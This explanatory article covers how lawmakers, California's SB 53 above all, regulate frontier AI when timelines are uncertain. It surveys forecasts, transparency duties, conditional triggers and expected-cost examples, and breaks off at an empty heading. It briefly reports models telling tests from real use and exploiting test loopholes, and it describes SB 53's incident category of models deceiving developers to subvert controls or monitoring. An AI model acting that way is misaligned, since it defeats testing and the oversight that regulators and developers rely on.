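# AI regulation designed for uncertain timelines: transparency duties and conditional triggers

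## Why does the date of powerful AI matter for regulation?

Governments have to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing when its most powerful forms will arrive. Some informed people expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work within a year or two, while others expect it around the middle of the century, and a law that suits one of these futures can be bad in the other. Since 2025, lawmakers, with California's among the first, have tried to write rules that make sense in both cases. Some of these rules require AI companies to disclose how they handle safety and report what goes wrong. Others take effect only when a stated condition is met, such as an AI model being able to help someone build a weapon.

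An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of power, usually that of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, defines this a little more concretely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is already doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Transformative AI is likely within a few years on the *short-timeline view* and likely decades away on the *long-timeline view*.

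Ord objects that this vocabulary squeezes a wide range of possibilities into a single year. When he wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known short-timeline forecasters, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Almost anyone would hear that as "three to five years from now", but Kokotajlo assigned 28 percent to the then-current American presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after and 24 percent to everything later. That spread gives a legislator almost no date to plan around. Ord's own estimate for transformative AI was even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years.

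The laws apply to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. American state laws identify them by *training compute*, the number of computing operations used to train a model on data, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute can be counted, and it roughly tracks ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent improvement largely, though not only, to scale, with training compute growing about fourfold a year. Lawmakers fear *catastrophic risk* from these models, the chance of mass death or enormous damage because a model helped with a biological attack or a large cyberattack, or slipped out of human control.

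### How far apart the forecasts are

Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, and its 2026 updates are a good record of the short-timeline view. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, used the milestone of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

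The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), derives such a date from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model tracks the amount above 1, which in the simplest version doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 once the Automated Coder exists. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

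The forecast date depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggest, after a correction, a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which brings the date forward to late 2027. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04 and leaving everything else unchanged gives a date of spring 2030. The forecasters acknowledge that most of these numbers come from staff surveys and personal judgement.

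On November 5, METR published a report on Anthropic. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone matters because it opens the way to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors with little or no human input.

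In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as moving his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the group as giving a 35 to 65 percent chance to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz takes the METR report seriously and welcomes the direction of the change, but he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The evidence is hard to check because, as Mother Jones noted, Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary. METR also measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests, a method the writer Ramez Naam distrusts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points to data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real work there is messier than the tests, the tasks that AI completes reliably are much shorter, and at OpenAI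 between June and October their length grew far more slowly than the charts he criticizes predict.

The best single source for the long-timeline view is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records, whom the institute calls superforecasters. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75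 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters said 2047.

The headline dates, 2027 and 2050, are for different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company, cost a fortune to run and be useless for other professional work, such as tax law. AGI, as the institute defines it, has to be on sale, fairly cheap and better than most professionals at nearly all their desk work. The AI Futures forecasts are also conditional on no one slowing AI development, while the panel's forecast is not. A person could therefore consistently give an early date for the superhuman researcher and a later one for AGI.

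Even allowing for their different definitions, the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures forecasts still disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The closest match to the panel's AGI in the AI Futures forecasts is AI that automates all white-collar work, which is given a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's figures imply a roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80 percent).

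The panel's answers are also half a year older than the METR report, and the panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR posted a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But progress on software tasks is little direct evidence of when AI will outdo every kind of professional, and the median forecast of 2050 may still prove about right.

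### Why a legislature cares

If powerful AI arrives soon, a legislature that waits for proof of danger could still be debating its first draft when the harm occurs. A bill takes a session or more to pass, companies need time to comply, and an agency has to hire people who understand the subject. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord doubts that waiting would bring the proof, arguing that the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain. He compares a minister who picks the convenient timeline to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who hears of a 20 percent chance of eruption next year and acts as if it were zero.

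If transformative AI is decades away, rules written today would govern a technology that the people writing them have never seen. Ord points out that the large language models behind today's chatbots did not exist nine years ago, and by 2035 the leading companies and core methods may both be different. The rules would also impose a burden every year, part of it on uses of AI in medicine, science or farming that people want.

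Requirements can become outdated much faster than that. Bommasani and colleagues report that much of the progress in AI in the months after September 2024 came from *inference scaling*, in which a model uses more computing power while it works on an answer. Developers could also reach a given level of performance with less compute than before. A law that judged danger by training compute alone would have started to become less effective within a year, so Bommasani and colleagues want any such threshold to come with a way to revise it or to replace compute with another measure.

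The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The report does not commit to a timeline. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

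The California report takes its statement of the dilemma from the first edition of the international report, in 2025, which warned more sharply that if abilities leap suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". Bommasani and colleagues connect the dilemma directly to timelines. They write that experts look at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, and some conclude that such risks are decades away while others think large-scale harm could come within months.

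Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice. If this continues, a legislature that waits several years could have test results from more models without being much more certain.

### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California faced this dilemma early with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of large AI models to test them rigorously for safety, reduce the dangers they found, and be able to shut a model down quickly with a "kill switch". Duties this heavy are easy to defend if dangerous models are close, but they look like a burden on a useful industry to someone who thinks such models are decades away. Opponents warned that the bill would stifle innovation and crush open-source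 AI, the models that developers release for others to use and modify. Both houses of the legislature passed it in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", as TIME reported.

Newsom then asked three scholars to work out what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Their working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025 and endorsed no bill. It did not take up the kill switch, and it organised its advice around the phrase "trust but verify". Scott Singer, one of its lead writers, told TIME that the idea came from Cold War arms control, where treaties provided for independent checks on compliance.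 For AI, this means accepting that companies know their own models best while giving outsiders some way to check their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish information about their safety practices and pre-release testing, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who examine models, and that governments collect reports of harm after release. They cite the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which had internal documentation of climate risk, while the public and lawmakers debated with much less information. They do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They argue that an industry's private knowledge is also evidence, and that lawmakers can require its disclosure without first deciding how dangerous the product is.

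Transparency duties partly resolve the evidence dilemma because they produce the evidence that everyone lacks, and they help more when there is more time. If dangerous models are twenty years away, lawmakers should learn a great deal about what to require from two decades of disclosures and incident reports. But if such models are only a year away, the reports may show a danger approaching that no one has the legal power to stop.

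### Duties now and duties later

California turned much of the working group's advice into law with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. Its central duties, to publish safety practices and report serious incidents, apply regardless of when anyone expects powerful AI to arrive. A company has to comply this year even if its models remain harmless for decades, so the case for such duties depends on keeping compliance costs low.

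In the other design, lawmakers write a duty, or a power for some official, that stays dormant until a specified condition, the *trigger*, is met. The trigger might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or an emergency declared by someone in authority. AI companies had already made promises of this form about their own models, called if-then commitments. Because the requirement has no effect until the condition is met, it can be much heavier than a disclosure duty, even a halt to a model's release, without burdening developers much in the meantime. People who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive can therefore both accept it, whether they expect it to take effect next year or to sit unused.

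Someone has to notice when a dormant rule's condition has been met. For frontier models, the people best placed to notice work at the companies the rule would bind, and what the government learns from those companies depends largely on what disclosure duties require them to report.

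## When does a rule make sense whether powerful AI is near or far?

The case for a dormant rule depends on guesses about how likely powerful AI is to arrive soon and, if it does, how likely the rule is to take effect in time.

A *timeline-robust rule* gives acceptable results whether powerful AI is near or far off. One way to test a proposal is to compare it with the rule that would be best if powerful AI were certainly near, and with the rule that would be best if it were certainly far off. The proposal passes if it falls only a little short of each. Doing nothing fails if powerful AI is near, and a ban on training new models probably fails if powerful AI is far off.

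In *Import AI 405* (2025), an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark applied a rougher version of this test to his own policy work. He had been advocating "no regret" actions, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They included building up outside organisations that test AI models, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, improving security at the leading AI companies, and investing in chip factories and electricity. The last is doubtful as a "no regret" action, because more chips and power also help companies build powerful AI sooner, and someone who expects it in 2027 might well regret the investment.

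Clark then asked whether these actions would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". He considered stronger measures, but he might regret them if he was wrong about the date. Extreme security would make life miserable for the companies' staff and slow their work. Mandatory testing by outsiders before release would add friction and could provoke the kind of backlash that SB 1047 met. Dramatic public warnings about a particular misuse could lead policymakers to ignore later warnings if the misuse never happened.

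Light measures fall short if powerful AI is near, and the stricter measures that might be enough are burdensome if it is far away. A trigger is meant to avoid this problem by putting the stricter measures into effect only when they are needed.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature can pass no rule, require a government licence for every frontier model from now on, or require disclosure now and add a trigger that introduces licensing once a model shows a dangerous ability. The figures below are invented. They represent all losses to society, including disasters, delayed medicines and paperwork, on a scale where 100 is the loss if powerful AI arrives within a few years without regulation.

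| Option | Cost if powerful AI is near | Cost if it is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 |
| Licensing now | 30 | 20 |
| Disclosure plus a trigger that works | 2 + 30 = 32 | 2 |
| Disclosure plus a trigger that fails | 2 + 100 = 102 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that powerful AI is near, and *q* the probability that the trigger works if it is. The *expected cost* of an option is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. With no rule, the expected cost is 100p. Licensing now has an expected cost of 30p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 10p. Disclosure plus a trigger has an expected cost of 2 + 30q + 100(1 − q), or 102 − 70q, if powerful AI is near, and 2 if it is not. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an overall expected cost of 2 + p(100 − 70q).

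Disclosure plus a trigger is therefore better than licensing when p(90 − 70q) is below 18, and better than no rule when pq is above about 0.029. If the trigger is 90 percent reliable (q = 0.9), this is the best of the three options for any p from about 3 to 67 percent. If the trigger is only 50 percent reliable, the range shrinks to about 6 to 33 percent. If reliability is below about 13 percent, disclosure plus a trigger is never the best option.

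A legislator who puts the chance that powerful AI is near at 60 percent and one who puts it at 10 percent should both vote for the trigger if they believe it is 90 percent reliable. The first expects a loss of about 24 with the trigger, against 26 with licensing, and the second expects a loss of about 6, against 10 with no rule. But if the first legislator thinks the trigger is only 50 percent reliable, her expected loss rises to 41 and she should hold out for licensing. People who disagree widely about how likely powerful AI is to be near (p) can therefore support the same rule only if they agree that the trigger's reliability (q) is fairly high.

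### Choosing without probabilities

Some people would refuse to put a number on p, which is understandable when an estimate is as wide as Ord's 3 to 100 years. Decision theorists have a criterion for such cases called *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the *regret* of an action as the gap between its result and the best result available in the situation that turns out to be real.

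Infrastructure planners sometimes call this method Least Worst Regret. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), they like it because it is cautious, needs no probabilities, and gives weight to the scenarios in which their choice makes a real difference. It has also been useful in climate policy, where *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked the policies by maximum regret.

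In the worked example, licensing is the best choice if powerful AI is near, and no rule is the best choice if it is far away. Licensing has a maximum regret of 20, from imposing it needlessly for decades. No rule has a maximum regret of 70. Disclosure plus a trigger has a regret of 2 if powerful AI is far away and 72 − 70q if it is near, where q is the trigger's reliability. Its maximum regret is therefore lower than that of licensing only if q is above about 0.74. At a reliability of 90 percent, its maximum regret is 9.

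That result still depends on a probability, because it averages over whether the trigger works. A legislator who won't guess p may also be unwilling to guess q. She could instead treat a failed trigger as its own scenario, in which disclosure plus a trigger costs 102 and licensing would have cost 30. The regret is then 72, which makes licensing the better choice under the regret criterion, however rare she thinks such failures are. The climate study, which faced a similar choice, averaged over uncertain numbers within each model and applied the regret criterion only to the uncertainty about which model was right.

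An older criterion, *maximin*, compares options only by their worst outcomes. Licensing has a worst cost of 30, and disclosure plus a trigger costs at least 32 if powerful AI is near, so maximin favours licensing even if the trigger never fails. A difference of only 2 in the bad case is an odd reason to impose licensing for decades. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) gives another example in which maximin and minimax regret favour different policies. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, judges maximin often too conservative. It also concludes that no method for such deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique robust answer.

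The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways society might learn about a technology's dangers (cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). But a speed limit presumably constrains the technology from the start, so the result is better evidence for adjusting rules as knowledge grows than for leaving them dormant until a trigger is met.

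### The value of deciding later

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a later choice open. The idea comes from finance and the study of investment. A company deciding whether to build a factory it can't easily sell should usually demand more than a small expected profit, because building now gives up the chance to wait and learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies adopting AI. It treats a small pilot project as a way to learn while postponing the larger commitment.

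In the worked example, if p is 30 percent and the legislature must choose today between licensing and no rule, licensing is the better choice, with an expected cost of 23. Disclosure plus a perfectly reliable trigger has an expected cost of 11, including the cost of disclosure, so being able to decide later reduces the expected cost by 12. If the trigger works only half the time, the expected cost is 21.5, a reduction of only 1.5.

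Waiting does not always create an option in this sense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* takes three conditions from earlier work by Adner and Levinthal: a credible right to act later, a limit on how much can go wrong in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A legislature that only promises to revisit AI in five years may satisfy none of them. A law with a trigger can supply the right and the decision, but it can't guarantee the limit on losses, because a dangerous model might do damage before anyone notices the trigger's condition has been met.

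At the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, built a whole strategy for AI governance on option value. They start from four assumptions:

- Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows much about what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
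- Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

They conclude from these that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly acquire the information, staff and legal tools to regulate well later. They recommend transparency and reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and much better pay and faster hiring for technical experts. They also suggest if-then rules, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law.

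The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. Import AI quotes their call for an "extraordinary amount" of money, effort and political capital. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted and a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history is still worth its cost. This is a good argument against spending too little, but it doesn't much help a budget office choose between measures, because advocates of many programmes could claim a 5 percent chance of helping.

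Most of their proposals would raise q, the trigger's reliability in the worked example. Raising it from 50 to 90 percent saves 28p, which is 14 for someone who puts p at 50 percent and 2.8 for someone who puts it at 10 percent. People on both sides of the timeline dispute should therefore want to put some resources into readiness, though they will disagree about how much.

Winter and Bullock do not propose a large expansion of emergency powers, because they worry that a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. The worry is reasonable, but omitting these powers limits how far their plan can raise q.

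### Where the example could mislead

The example assumes that the trigger never goes off by mistake. Suppose it sometimes does when powerful AI is far away, and each false alarm imposes the full burden of 20 from unnecessary licensing. A legislator who puts p at 10 percent and q at 90 percent will prefer no rule once the chance of a false alarm exceeds about 24 percent. If she puts p at 5 percent, the limit falls to about 6 percent. So people with the longest timelines have the most reason to care how precisely the law defines its trigger.

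A false alarm could come from a bad test or from an official who wants to use the power. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators given a new power will look for reasons to use it. They answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that duties to report information or protect whistleblowers are hard to abuse anyway. In Import AI, Clark agreed with all of their recommendations but resisted this answer, noting that a sufficiently motivated government can find ways to use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters intended.

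The argument also depends on the cost of disclosure. Disclosure plus a trigger beats no rule only if disclosure costs less than 70pq. For a legislator who puts p at 5 percent and q at 90 percent, that limit is about 3, not far above the assumed cost of 2. Winter and Bullock make a decent case that the burden can be this light. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. However, Winter and Bullock want independent audits to follow, and they accept that these would be a heavier burden. A legislator with long timelines who votes for the reporting rule may reasonably ask what further requirements would follow.

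The harm figures in the table are harder to agree on than either of these. A person who thinks powerful AI could kill everyone would not accept 100 as the harm from meeting it unprepared. If the figure is 1,000 and the trigger is 90 percent reliable, disclosure plus a trigger beats licensing only when p is below about 15 percent, down from 67 percent. Someone else might think licensing would do far more harm than the table allows. Winter and Bullock mention the argument that heavy regulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. If the harm from decades of unnecessary licensing is 60 instead of 20, the limit rises to about 87 percent. The two camps therefore need to agree on q and also, roughly, on how bad the disaster and licensing would be.

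Treating q as a single number is another simplification, since q is probably lowest on the shortest timelines. Winter and Bullock expect capacity-building to take years. If powerful AI is ten years away, an agency has time to recruit experts, test its procedures and learn from early mistakes, but if it is eighteen months away, the agency may still be hiring when the trigger should go off. The rule is therefore less likely to get the agreement it needs, because someone who expects powerful AI next year has good reason to be pessimistic about the trigger as well.

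Finally, scoring the absence of a rule as zero when powerful AI is far away assumes that a later legislature will be free to act, and will act well, once the danger gets close. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Winter and Bullock add that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist.

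SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have been an early example of a law whose definitions soon went out of date. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1, which was among the best systems of its day. California would have needed another bill to correct the definition.

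A slow legislature makes doing nothing worse. If starting from scratch in 2040 would mean a loss to society of even 3, and starting disclosure now would avoid that loss, then disclosure plus a trigger is better than no rule on long timelines too. But a slow legislature also makes triggers less reliable if they need a vote at the critical moment. A duty that takes effect automatically, or a definition that an agency can revise, should work better.

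People who work on AI safety also disagree about which timelines to plan for. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney slightly favours short ones because fewer people will have had time to help if powerful AI comes soon, the near future is easier to predict, and switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance that powerful AI will have arrived. But he also notes that some work, such as certain international agreements, may need many sequential steps that no one can rush at the end.

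Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor put more weight on such slow work in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. Backing a candidate for state office, for example, is more valuable if the candidate has time to reach a more influential post. They and Delaney discuss how people should spend their careers and money, but a legislature faces a similar choice. Training a team to test frontier models takes years whatever the timeline, so it should start before anyone has settled on the exact trigger.

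### Too weak for one future, unnecessary in the other

A critic could accept all this arithmetic and still object that a middle option can suit neither future. A disclosure law with an untested trigger would be too weak if powerful AI is near, and if it is decades away, the law would be a bureaucratic exercise for a danger that may look completely different when it comes.

Bullock (2026) concedes part of this in an article defending the proposal. He accepts that his approach does not go far enough for someone confident that strict regulation is worth its downsides, and that a libertarian may see it as handing the government a hammer. But he argues that it is better than the status quo under most worldviews. He also expects companies to benefit, because a sudden public demand for regulation would do them less harm if the government already knew how to regulate competently.

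The reply is convincing against the charge that the law is unnecessary. People don't feel cheated by fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down, and a few decades of disclosure would be similarly tolerable if disclosure really is cheap. The reply is less convincing against the charge that the law is too weak, because the status quo may be the wrong comparison. For a legislator who puts p at 80 percent and q at 50 percent, disclosure plus a trigger has an expected loss of 54, compared with 80 for no rule and 28 for licensing. Bullock is right that she should prefer it to no rule, but she would be much worse off if passing it ruled out licensing.

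Anthropic's own position moved in this direction. In June 2026, Amodei described transparency laws and other measures that preserve optionality as "not enough", though they had "felt like all that was possible". He argued that evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the preceding months, particularly because of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic now called for binding audits of frontier models. Fifteen months earlier, Clark had listed mandatory testing before release among the actions he might regret.

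Winter and Bullock argue that people who want a treaty banning frontier AI development should support modest measures such as transparency laws while they keep campaigning for ambitious ones. They point out that California and New York have passed transparency laws, whereas such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future. Their advice is good if a disclosure law makes the next law easier to pass, but not if legislators treat that law as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

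## What do the frontier AI transparency laws require?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to write and publish their approach to catastrophic risk, follow it, and tell the state when certain things go wrong. It doesn't set a standard for how safe an AI model has to be. Winter and Bullock cite the law as a sign that modest measures can pass. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share much of its wording.

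### Who SB 53 covers

A company becomes a *frontier developer* when it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or starts a training run meant to be that large. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its main training run. It excludes inference scaling, which means using more computation when the model runs, so the law would not cover a smaller model that became dangerous mainly through inference scaling.

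The heavier duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, defined as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an equally dangerous model and have to disclose much less. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

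Nearly every duty depends on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. SB 53 counts a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
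- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor does a fall in the value of a company's shares.

Under the enacted cyberattack clause, a gang that used a model to attack a power grid but supervised it at every step would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) examined that July, was broader and listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among its dangerous capabilities.

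### What a developer publishes and what it files privately

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses to recognise a dangerous model, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

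The law does not dictate what developers must answer. In a second analysis, written in September on the final version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply by explaining that it does not use outside assessors.

Under SB 53, once a company has published its framework, it must follow it, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This is the strongest part of the law, because it makes previously voluntary promises legally binding. Its weakness is that the company can also rewrite those promises. The company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the new version doesn't have to be as strict as the old one, so a company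 can drop a promise it finds inconvenient if it does so publicly.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model it releases. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their frameworks. The report can be part of a *system card*, the technical document that leading companies already publish with their models, which keeps the extra cost low. Developers have until the model's release to publish the report, so the state may first read about a risk on the day customers get access to the model.

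SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company. A large frontier developer must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it reports to the office. This provision matters most if timelines are short, because the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would first work inside a company, perhaps well before a public release. The state would receive only a summary of the company's own assessment, and the public would not see the summary because these filings are exempt from California's public-records law.

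Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

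### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires reports of *critical safety incidents*, of which there are four kinds:

1. Unauthorized "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". *Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has copied the model.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon that a model helped someone make.
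3. "Loss of control of a frontier model", if someone dies or suffers "bodily injury" because of it.
4. Deception by the model itself, if it "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" it is under. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the model acts "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

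Only the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception by a model, can occur before anyone has been harmed. It could give an earlier warning, but the company has to decide for itself whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury, which might be a year later.

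A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

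Incident reports are also exempt from the public-records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incidents. Secrecy should make companies more willing to describe a failure in detail, and it keeps details that could help an attacker out of public view. But it also leaves little information for outside researchers who might recognise a pattern.

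### Whistleblowers, penalties and revisions

Because companies decide what qualifies as an incident, the law also protects employees who report concerns, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

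If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and brief officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the disclosure. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations but may not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no violation.

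Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, the cap equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the penalty section does not mention them, so a start-up that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department should consider how easily a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and how easily an outsider can check. But the department can't change the definitions itself, so if training becomes so efficient that a dangerous model needs only a tenth of the computing power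 it would need today, the legislature will have to pass another bill before SB 53 covers that model.

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services has designated it. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, breaking that standard also violates SB 53. The developer must still produce the framework and the transparency report. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

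### What the legislature took out

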